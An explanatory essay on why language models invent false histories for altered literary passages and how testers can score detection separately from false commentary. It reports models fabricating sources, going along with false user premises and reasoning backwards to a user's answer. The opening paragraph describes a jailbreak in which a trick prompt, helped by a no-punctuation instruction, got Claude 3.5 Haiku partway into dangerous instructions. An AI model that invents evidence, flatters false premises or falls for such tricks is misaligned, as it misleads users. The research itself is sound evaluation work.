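Some evidence suggests that starting a sentence can commit a model to finishing it. Anthropic studied a trick prompt that got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin giving dangerous instructions. The model usually finished the sentence before refusing to continue. Pressure to stay grammatical and consistent seems to have delayed the refusal, and telling the model not to use punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective. A model that has written "'Lease' first appeared in" may be under similar pressure to supply a place and a date, even if it could have admitted ignorance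 at the start of the sentence.

If making a correction commits the model to a full explanation, the model should invent less when asked about the source of "lease" in a new conversation than when asked for the correction and the source in one reply.

### Questions that assume an answer

Someone who asks "What was changed, and why?" *presupposes*, or takes for granted, that the model can find out the reason for the change. Mendelson's question about the missing words in *The Waves* also contains a presupposition.

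*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on questions built from about 13,000 claims in health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was presented in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. Even with reasoning enabled, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article, the figure was 37% to 70%.

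The researchers also read 240 answers in which two reasoning models had supported false claims. In 57% of these cases, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, and in most of those it then made small errors that led to a confident but wrong conclusion. About 12% of the failures involved made-up evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a report or article. "Cite the edition where this reading first appeared" is a similar request and is probably riskier than "Is anything wrong here?"

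A model can also build an explanation backwards from what the user has supplied. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a cosine that it couldn't calculate directly and told it what answer the user had got by hand. The model's internal activity showed that it worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. If a user suggests that "lease" comes from a Victorian edition, a model might similarly invent a history that supports the suggestion.

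Telling a model to question every assumption can make it reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that models that simply answered a question rarely rejected its false assumptions. Methods designed to find false assumptions caught more of them but also rejected true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions from questions about cancer without outside sources, it correctly rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With reasoning, the figures were 98% and 22%.

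The researchers found that about 13 of 100 sampled real chat questions contained a false presupposition. After weighting the results by that share, they concluded that answering directly worked best overall. The equivalent risk with altered books is that a model told to distrust the text or the question will reject genuine wording and real editions.

The wording of a question can't explain every case, because some models add false details that the user didn't ask for. But if wording is a major cause, models should invent sources much more often when the user asks for a source.

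### Predictions that would separate the causes

Researchers could tell these causes apart by using the same altered passages and changing one condition at a time. The count of invented sources, like the false-commentary rate, should include only cases where the model correctly spotted a change. Otherwise, a model that missed most of the changes would seem less prone to inventing sources.

Comparing two versions of one model, trained with different rewards, would isolate the effect of rewards better than adding a penalty to the prompt. The penalty would also indicate that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, which might help if the real problem were the question's wording.

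| Proposed cause | Comparison | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names suppress "I don't know" | Equally well-remembered passages, with and without the names of the author and characters | More invented sources with the names | No difference |
| The signal fades | The question comes right after the altered sentence, or several pages later | More invented sources after the delay, mostly when the model points to the wrong place | Equally many when it identifies the exact word |
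| Training rewards guesses | Two versions of one model, trained with and without credit for "I don't know" | Fewer invented sources with the credit, and equally good detection | No difference, or fewer only because the model reports fewer changes |
| A correction commits the model to an explanation | The model gives the correction and the source in one reply, or the source in a new conversation | Fewer invented sources in the new conversation | No difference |
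| The question assumes an answer | "Is anything wrong here?" or "Which edition is this from?" | Many more invented sources when the user asks for an edition | Almost as many when nobody asks |

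## How to score detection and commentary separately

Testing these predictions would require separate scores for detection and false commentary. No published benchmark appears to report both for altered literature, though several cover related tasks with other material. *ReFACT* tests detection, localisation and correction in separate stages, using scientific answers with marked errors, but has no stage for explaining how an error arose. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) covers detection, localisation and explanation, but for answers to questions in Arabic. Cetoli had labels for noticing and correcting a swapped word, but none for inventing a reason for the swap.

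*Halluscoring 2026* (2026), on a competition about Arabic answers, points out that an answer about Islam can be right on its main point but wrong about a verse number, a quotation or an attribution, much like the Austen answer. The competing systems had to spot the false answer and pick the right one from six options, so they produced no commentary to score. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* notes that most tests don't check whether a model can recover the true answer after it spots a bad one.

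A tester who has the original text and makes every change could fill this gap with fairly little effort, because the tester knows the true source of each altered word.

### Passages, edits and controls

Half the passages should come from familiar texts and half from little-known ones, to show whether false commentary depends on familiarity. The two halves should otherwise be similar. Tighidet and colleagues point out that some earlier tests compared fictitious documents with an unrelated factual set, so a gap in scores could have come from harder questions. They avoided this by building both versions of each document from one template. Passages from published novels can't be built from a template, so the tester has to choose similar ones instead, for example by pairing *A Christmas Carol* with *The Battle of Life* (1846), a Christmas book by Dickens that few people read today. Because fame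 is only a rough guide to what a model has memorized, the tester should also blank out a word in each intact passage and check, in a separate conversation, whether the model can supply it.

The edits should include substitutions, insertions and deletions, some subtle and some absurd. For each edit, the tester records the position, the original wording and the new wording, then searches other editions in case the new wording is a genuine reading.

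Every altered passage needs an intact twin, which the model sees in a separate conversation. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show what can go wrong without this comparison. They gave 15 open models pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, with a medical error in one note of each pair, and calculated the *both-correct rate*:

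both-correct rate = pairs with the faulty note flagged and the correct note passed / all pairs

Flipping a coin for each note would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, but 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that. On one test set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest rates of getting both notes right, between 4.5% and 5.9%, because they flagged nearly every note. Flagging every note gives an F1 of 67% when half the notes are faulty. GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the study, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs on the same set.

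Even quoting the right sentence was weak evidence of a real detection. When a model flagged both notes in a pair from that set, it still quoted the erroneous sentence from the faulty note about 70% of the time. So if a model objects to "lease" in the altered Austen sentence, the tester should check that it doesn't also object to "wife" in the original.

NC Bench (2026), a small independent website, has a similar control for fiction. The model must report any contradictions between a story and a list of facts about its world, and in the control there are none. In a February 2026 run, GLM 4.6 scored 0% for correctly replying "no violations" and 33% for not inventing any. The site combines these into an overall score of 16.7%, which is less informative than the separate scores.

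Genuine variants are a further control, because they would expose a model that dismisses every unfamiliar reading as tampering. The first book edition of Dickens's *Great Expectations* (1861) ends with "the shadow of no parting from her", and later editions with "no shadow of another parting from her". A model should attribute the 1861 wording to an early edition rather than call it a modern misprint. These passages need their own score, because noticing an unusual but genuine reading isn't a false alarm in the ordinary sense.

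### Open and leading questions

The tester should put each passage to the model in several new conversations, with a different question each time:

- "What is happening in this passage?" gives no hint of a change.
- "Is anything wrong with this passage?" invites a check but allows the answer "no".
- "Which edition is this reading from?" assumes that an edition has it.

The question about editions helps the model detect the change, so answers to it shouldn't count towards the detection score. It is still worth asking, because models that do equally well on neutral questions can differ greatly on leading ones. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, had models judge true and false statements about 1,000 popular films. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's reasoning model were right about 91% of the time. In a second test, a user named favourite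 scenes taken from false statements that the same model had written earlier. Grok went along with 11.2% of them, Gemini with 58.7% and DeepSeek with 64.6%. The pattern was similar for 1,000 novels.

In the experiment that gave the paper its title, a user chatting about a film asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" GPT-5 confirmed that the scene existed for 46.1% of films, and for 67.9% after the user pressed the point once more. The figures for Claude Opus 4 were 7.8% and 9.2%. The researchers estimated that 11.6% of the films do mention Hitler, so some of these confirmations were correct. The models had to rely on memory in all these tests, whereas a test with an altered passage gives them the text.

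### Marking the claims in an answer

Suppose that the tester changes "Marley was dead" to "Marley was deaf", and a model makes these invented claims:

| Claim | Checked against | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "Deaf" is wrong | The original | Correct detection and localisation |
| Dickens wrote "dead" | The original | Correct restoration |
| "Deaf" comes from an 1846 Leipzig reprint | The record of edits | False commentary |
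| It may also be a scanning error | The record of edits | Wrong, but hedged |
| The story came out in 1843 | A reference work | True, but not about the change |
| "Deaf" spoils the joke about the door-nail | Nothing | Opinion, not scored |

The record of edits makes the most troublesome claims easy to mark. The tester doesn't have to search library catalogues for the Leipzig reprint, having typed "deaf" and already checked that no known edition contains it. The hedged guess about scanning is also wrong, but it isn't a confabulation as defined earlier, so it belongs in a separate count.

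Scoring detection and localisation separately matters because a system can be good at one and bad at the other. In *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a test of software that looks for false statements in medical answers, the system with the second-best average detection score did no better than chance at locating the errors. A strict marking rule from *FindTheFlaws* (2025) would help here. It gives an explanation credit only if it names the same errors as the reference explanation.

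Recording the type of each false claim would also be useful. *LongNovel* (2026) sorts errors in summaries of novels into six types: entities, numbers, relationships, events, the order of events, and causes. Commentary on altered texts would need at least one more type, for invented editions, critics and other sources.

### A worked example with 200 passages

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 altered passages and the original version of each. The model flags 160 of the altered passages and 10 of the originals. For simplicity, assume that the model identifies the changed word and restores the original wording in all 160 correct flags. Of those 160 answers, 48 also contain at least one false claim about the change.

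| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 160 of 200 altered | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| False alarms | 10 of 200 intact | 5% | 3% to 9% |
| False-commentary rate | 48 of 160 correct flags | 30% | 23% to 38% |
| Fully correct answers | 112 of 200 altered | 56% | 49% to 63% |

The intervals show how much the rates could vary by chance with this many passages. They use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%:

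(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 160, the interval is 23.4% to 37.5%.

The model would score 350 out of 400, or 87.5%, on its flags alone. The both-correct rate would be between 75% and 80%, depending on how many of the 10 false alarms fell on twins of passages whose changes the model had found. Any invented histories that come with those false alarms need to be counted separately.

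### Why a better model can look worse

The false-commentary rate includes only the changes that a model finds, so two models' rates usually cover different passages. A better detector also finds subtler edits, and it may know less about those passages. Suppose that a weaker model finds only 100 of the 200 changes, all of which the model in the example also finds:

| | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
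|---|---|---|
| Changes found | 100 | 160 |
| False commentary on everything it found | 20 (20%) | 48 (30%) |
| False commentary on the 100 that both found | 20 (20%) | 15 (15%) |
| False commentary on the 60 that only it found | None to count | 33 (55%) |
| Fully correct answers, out of 200 | 80 (40%) | 112 (56%) |

The stronger model has a higher overall rate of false commentary because it also attempted 60 harder passages that the other model missed. It does better on the passages that both models detected.

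Comparing only the shared passages removes this distortion. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) handles a similar problem the same way. Its models gave correct final answers less often when their reasoning contained an invented fact (26.4% against 41.4% on one set of questions). But hard questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared good and bad reasoning within each question.

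The shared passages are still selected, and probably easy, so they can't show how the weaker model would comment on subtle edits. A tester could find out by telling both models which word has changed and asking for comments on all 200 passages. This would measure commentary separately from detection, although the hint might itself encourage the models to invent false commentary.

The gap between 15 and 20 could also be luck. A fair test uses only the passages where exactly one of the models made a false claim. If the weaker model alone made one on 12 passages and the stronger model alone on 7, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time.

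### Longer answers have more chances to err

A model that says more can have a higher false-commentary rate even if each of its claims is just as reliable. If every claim has the same independent chance e of being false, the chance of at least one false claim among k is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If e is 5%, the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is about 10% for two claims, 30% for seven and 64% for 20. The model in the example could have reached its 30% by making seven claims about each change and getting one in 20 wrong. That would be about 56 false claims out of 1,120, spread over 48 answers. A model that made only two claims about each change, with the same error rate per claim, would look three times as good.

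The tester should report the error rate per claim and the average number of claims alongside the false-commentary rate. The tester should count only claims about the change, because a model could otherwise lower its error rate by adding safe remarks such as "Austen was an English novelist".

Longer answers also tend to be less accurate per claim. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at several lengths. The share of true claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They concluded that the model was running out of reliable knowledge. Errors didn't accumulate much. When the researchers put a false statement, such as a wrong birth date, into the opening sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as without it. Chakrabarti found that errors snowballed much more in open models.

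Zhao and colleagues found that one false claim made the next slightly more likely to be false. Claims in the same answer are therefore not fully independent, and the 1,120 claims give less information than 1,120 separate answers would. To calculate an interval for the error rate per claim, the tester should repeatedly resample whole answers.

### Claims that can't be checked and editions that disagree

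Some claims are too obscure to settle. For example, a model's remark about how Dickens's friends reacted to the real opening could be true even if nothing online confirms it. But if a model says that an editor once defended "deaf" in a private letter, and it is referring to the altered sentence, the record of edits refutes the claim.

When nobody can verify some of the claims about a passage's history, the simplest approach is to report the false-commentary rate as a range. Suppose that 48 of 160 answers contain false commentary and the other 112 appear correct, but 16 of those 112 each contain an unverifiable claim. The rate is 30% (48 of 160) if all of those claims are true and 40% (64 of 160) if all are false.

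Automatic checkers often hide this range by treating "not enough information" as "false". *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in its main results, as does *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of claims in long research reports. This would be reasonable for a named edition that appears in no catalogue, but too harsh for a remark that reference works don't cover.

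The tester's answer key may be wrong because editions differ, as with Hagrid's line about Sirius's bike. The tester should state which edition each original passage comes from and accept any wording that appears in another published edition.

The answer key also needs a procedure for corrections. Huang and colleagues let a model challenge a claim's label by submitting evidence. An expert compares the evidence with the existing reasons and decides whether to change the label before the researchers score the model. The initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and three rounds of challenges took the rest. The labels may drift towards the habits of the models that challenge them, so the researchers plan a fresh expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

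### How accurate are automatic claim checkers?

Checking more than a thousand claims by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In most systems, a language model splits an answer into short claims, searches for evidence on each, and decides whether the evidence supports it.

Models can split answers into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 others made no sense without their context. Wang and colleagues are more critical, and give examples of splitting that changes a sentence's meaning or breaks it up too finely. *EAVer* (2026) scores the splitting separately from the verdicts, so that a mistake at one step isn't blamed on the other.

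The verdicts are less reliable, and their accuracy depends heavily on the subject. The table combines results from three studies, which used different measures. The biography results show agreement with the majority of three human checkers on 786 claims. The results for answers on mixed subjects show *balanced accuracy*, the average of two accuracies, one for supported sentences and one for unsupported sentences. The results for research reports show ordinary accuracy.

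| Checker | Biographies | Mixed subjects | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | – | – |
| SAFE | 84.5% | – | 55.9% |
| BAFE | 89.3% | – | – |
| VeriScore | – | 74.4% | 52.5% |
| FastFact | – | 65.1% | – |
| ElementCheck | – | 73.8% | – |
| DeepFact-Eval | – | – | 83.4% |

SAFE's fall from 84.5% to 55.9% is too large to ignore, even though the columns use different measures. On the mixed subjects, the checkers were only 48% to 57% accurate when they had to distinguish false claims from those with too little evidence. Guessing would score 33%.

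The history of a novel's text is probably closer to a research report than to a biography, because the evidence is scattered across catalogues and specialist editions. DeepFact-Eval did best on research reports because it processes whole documents and runs follow-up queries on them, but it costs about $1.16 per claim, or roughly $1,300 for all 1,120 claims in the example. The table's figures come from models that are now old, and accuracy improves with better ones. DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% when it ran on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1.

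A checker who has the record of edits to an altered novel would mainly need to look up claims about genuine variants and the author's life.

### Model judges and human readers

A judge's task is easier when the tester already knows the truth. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could recognise every mistake. The best model judges identified known false statements with an F1 of 0.93. Dutta and colleagues' judge also scored 0.93 against human labels in the test with made-up favourite scenes, but only 0.82 in the test about Hitler references.

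Judges can also make the same errors they are supposed to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. Judges therefore inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Using judges from several companies may not solve this, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge from different companies.

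Human readers aren't necessarily better. In Zhao and colleagues' study, three people who checked biographies with full access to the internet agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims in their own fields. About four-fifths of those claims contained planted errors, so marking every claim as unsupported would have scored about 80%. After three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents, they reached 90.9%. This suggests giving human markers the record of edits and a proposed verdict with its evidence.

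If a model does most of the judging, a sample of human marks can correct its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For false commentary, *sensitivity* is the share of answers with a false claim that the judge catches, and *specificity* is the share of clean answers that it passes. Suppose that the figure of 48 out of 160 had come from a model judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%:

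(0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

The true rate would then be about 20%, because many of the judge's 48 objections would be mistaken. If those two percentages came from 100 hand-marked answers of each kind, the 95% interval would be about 7% to 32%, much wider than the interval in the example because it includes uncertainty about the judge.

The correction can mislead if the tester measures the judge's accuracy on one model's answers and applies it to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, varies between models. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to the wrong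 conclusion, with high confidence, about which was more accurate. A tester who wants to compare two models' false-commentary rates should therefore mark a sample of answers from each by hand.

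## Catching false commentary without the original text

A tester who alters a passage knows where the new word came from, but a teacher who finds the "lease" sentence in a student's essay, or an editor working from a scan, may have only the sentence and the model's answer. To check the answer, they can repeat the question, search for evidence or change the prompt. Anyone running an open-weight model can also examine its internal activity.

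Most tests of these methods report AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The tests used trivia, biographies and similar material, so their results are a better guide to how the methods compare than to how well any would work on an altered novel.

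### Asking the same question several times

A model that invents an answer may invent a different one next time. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a measure of this variation, *semantic entropy*, in 2023. The 2024 version, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The researchers used ten answers.
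2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, needs only the share of answers pₖ in each group:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the words missing from Neville's sentence in *The Waves*. Four answers have Bernard wearing the tie in mourning for the Frenchman, three have him dressed like the Frenchman, two make the tie a gift from him, and one adds a beard:

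H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats

The maximum entropy for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when no two agree. If all ten answers mentioned mourning, the entropy would be zero, the same as for ten correct answers. Asking the question repeatedly therefore catches inventions that vary between answers but misses any that the model repeats every time. It also doesn't reveal the right answer, since none of the four groups matches Yourcenar's "transformed into".

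The grouping can also cause false alarms. The researchers asked the model when a television service had launched, and it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software put these in separate groups, so it treated a correct answer as doubtful.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. It did less well in a later paper, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 detection methods under the same conditions. On question answering, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. A measure that needs less computation, based on the probability the model assigned to its own wording, scored 0.67 to 0.76. *OpenHalDet* used five repeated answers instead of ten, as well as different models and questions, and any of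 these could explain the drop.

Newer methods try to improve on semantic entropy. *BEACON* (2026) combines it with 30 other signals, and its best run scored 0.82, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains the model to vary its answers more, so that its uncertainty is easier to detect.

#### Long answers

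Two long replies about the same novel may differ only because they cover different topics. The 2024 version therefore splits a reply into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the software calculates the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

For the Austen answer, one question might be "Where did the reading 'lease' first appear?" If the new answers mention Edinburgh, Bath and a scanning error, the Dublin printing looks invented. But the question presupposes that the reading appeared somewhere, so it could produce the same false history every time.

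The method is weaker on inventions that build on earlier ones. Chakrabarti found that when one unsupported claim directly followed another, its semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower than that of the first claim in the run. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common. So the method might flag the Dublin printing but miss the critic Penhallow, whose defence of "lease" depends on that printing.

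#### Inventions that stay the same

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separately tested stable errors, in which the model's usual answer and 15 further answers all had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
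| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails partly because the test defines a stable error as one where the answers agree. Larger models won't necessarily solve the problem. As models grew, unstable errors became much rarer, but stable ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

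Different models tend to make different stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. If one model keeps citing the same Dublin printing, it makes sense to ask a model from another company.

Another option is to reword the question. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were usually enough to show whether any phrasing would get the right answer from a model. They then re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors. Errors that persisted through every rewording were the hardest to correct, even with outside information. The detectors also gave higher error scores to replies in which the model admitted uncertainty than to confident errors, so some of their apparent success may come from flagging answers that readers already had reason to doubt.

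### Reading the model's internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether what it is writing is false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for long answers. They had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out names, dates, citations and similar items in other models' answers, search the web for each one and label those it couldn't support. They then trained a probe to predict the labels from the activation h of each token:

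risk = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the numbers w and b, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The risk for a name or date is the highest value among its tokens. A second version of the probe also slightly adjusts the model. The table gives the AUROC for answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
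| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes transferred well to the medical and mathematical question sets, which were not part of the training. They transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

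A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when most claims are true. In long factual answers, the better probe caught 72% of invented items at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones. The worked example of 200 altered passages had 1,120 claims, 56 of them false. If the same rates applied there, the probe would catch about 40 of the false claims but also flag about 106 true ones, so just over a quarter of its warnings would be right.

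Obeso and colleagues trained the probes to find invented items, so they can miss a false connection between real ones. A probe might flag "Josiah Penhallow", an invented name, but miss a false claim that R. W. Chapman, a real editor of Austen, defended "lease".

Most readers can't see the internal activity of a commercial model, but they could run its answer through an open model. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe from one open model to check another's answers, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They didn't test answers from commercial models.

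### Whether probes detect truth or familiarity

A probe that responds to familiar names instead of true statements would be a poor guide to commentary on famous books. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this problem. The researchers divided wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant the error came from an association with the name. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together.

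For Llama 3 8B, the best probe separated errors without such an association from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93. For errors based on an association, its AUROC was only 0.69. The probability the model assigned to its own answer did no better than chance at detecting these errors, with an AUROC of 0.49.

Associated errors were also more common for famous subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A claim that "lease" comes from an edition by John Murray could be an error of this kind, because Murray published Austen, including *Emma*, but not the first edition of *Pride and Prejudice*.

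The gap between recognising a name and getting the facts right is especially clear in small models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Measures of internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. Yet that model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes under strict marking and only 6 under more lenient marking. No internal measure consistently separated right from wrong answers about athletes the models recognised.

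Semantic entropy was worse at spotting invented names (0.71 to 0.83) but better at separating right from wrong answers about famous names (up to 0.87). The two methods evidently detect different things, so using both makes sense.

Other results suggest that probes can detect more than familiarity. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one of five kinds of statement and tested them on the others. The kinds included definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction, such as Frodo carrying the Ring to Mordor. Probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. Since the true and false statements were written in pairs, a probe that responded only to familiar names would have had difficulty separating them.

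The same probes scored only about 0.55 when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Adding examples of this to the probes' training data largely solved the problem. Without those examples, a leading remark such as "I'm sure this is from a Victorian edition" could encourage a model to invent a false history and also make it harder for a probe to detect.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) may reconcile these findings. It describes two internal signals of truth, one that models tend to use for facts they know well and another for facts beyond their knowledge. A probe that works on claims about Frodo might therefore be much less useful for claims about an obscure printing history.

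### Checking claims against a trusted edition

Retrieval adds outside evidence, while repeated questions and probes examine only the model. Like the automatic claim checkers, the reader looks for a source for each claim in the answer, keeps the claims that the sources support, corrects those they contradict and marks the rest as unverified. A reliable copy of *Pride and Prejudice* is enough to check the wording, but checking the claim about the Dublin printing requires textual notes, a bibliography or a library catalogue.

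Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested a method that filters claims automatically. It scores each claim against a reference text and removes those below a threshold. The method sets the threshold from labelled examples, aiming for

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims, and an answer that the filter leaves empty counts toward that 90%.

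This guarantee depends on the new claims resembling the labelled examples. When Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of filtered answers without errors fell sharply. Adding a similar proportion of false claims to the labelled examples brought that share back to the target, but the stricter threshold left many more answers empty. They also found that small models trained to judge whether one text implies another matched or beat large language models as scorers, while using a small fraction of the computation.

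A model with web search also misses errors. To test their labelling system, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged names, dates and other items. This task is fairly similar to checking an altered text, but the model dates from 2025, and facts from Wikipedia are much easier to look up than the history of a novel's misprints.

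#### When the source is wrong

Chen and colleagues assumed that the reference was correct and contained the necessary information. If a search returned a corrupt copy in which "wife" had become "lease", the checker would reject the right word and might accept a false story about "lease". Several matching pages would be little help if they all came from the same scan.

Even the true first edition can mislead readers. The first edition of *The Waves* contains the broken sentence, so checking it could seem to prove that nothing is missing.

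A link in an answer may also fail to support the claim beside it, as happened when systems answered Mendelson's question about *The Waves* and cited pages that contradicted their answers. A claim is unverified until the reader finds a sentence on the linked page that supports it. If the page contradicts the claim, at least one of the two is wrong.

### Changing the prompt

#### Permission to say "I don't know"

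Kim and colleagues included the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" in some of their prompts, and found that detection methods then had particular trouble with the confident errors that remained. Such an instruction can therefore reduce guessing without making the remaining answers trustworthy. Without one, some models hardly ever decline to answer or express doubt. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them obscure or invented.

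Abstaining also loses correct answers, and the cost varies greatly:

- GPT-5 lost about one in seven correct answers when it had to abstain whenever two of its answers disagreed.
- Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions that had led to errors unconnected with the subject's name. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.
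- Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer as soon as the probe's risk score passed a threshold. They estimate that a meaningful reduction in errors currently costs about half the correct answers.

These tests used different questions, so their results can't be ranked directly. An editor may accept even the highest loss of correct answers for claims about a text's history, because a missing note does less harm than a false one. That loss would be too high for claims about the wording, which are easier to check and which the model is more likely to get right.

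#### Separate questions for wording and source

That difference is a reason to ask about the wording and the source separately. The reader can first ask only for the original word, then start a new conversation and ask a neutral question such as "Does any known edition have 'lease' here, or is its origin unknown?" The second question shouldn't mention Dublin, since the model might then defend the claim.

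Nobody appears to have measured this method on altered literature. The best support comes from the *Seinfeld* experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 often wrongly corrected a user's message but almost never made the same mistake when asked directly. Direct questions worked there because the model had learned the answer. With an invented printing, a second question can at most make it easier to get an admission of ignorance from the model.

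#### Asking the model to review its answer

A model can also check its own work. In *chain-of-verification*, the model checks the facts in its draft before giving a final answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes this as a way to reduce errors in medicine. It is simpler to ask the model whether its answer is true, or how confident it is. On question answering, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77 for the first question and 0.62 to 0.68 for the second. Asking whether an answer is true is therefore more useful than asking for a confidence rating, but it still misses many errors.

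*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) also found that models caught more false statements on subjects they knew more about, so self-review is weakest where readers need it most. A model should therefore be better at catching a wrong word in a famous sentence than an invented edition. Asking a second copy of the model may not help, because a second copy approved the mistaken complaint about the white bear in the folk tale about trolls. Approval in a review is weak evidence that commentary is accurate, though an objection is worth following up.

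### An order of checks for an editor or teacher

1. Find out where the copy came from. The student, website or scanning software may turn out to be the source of the change.
2. Check the wording in a scholarly edition, or in two copies that don't derive from the same scan.
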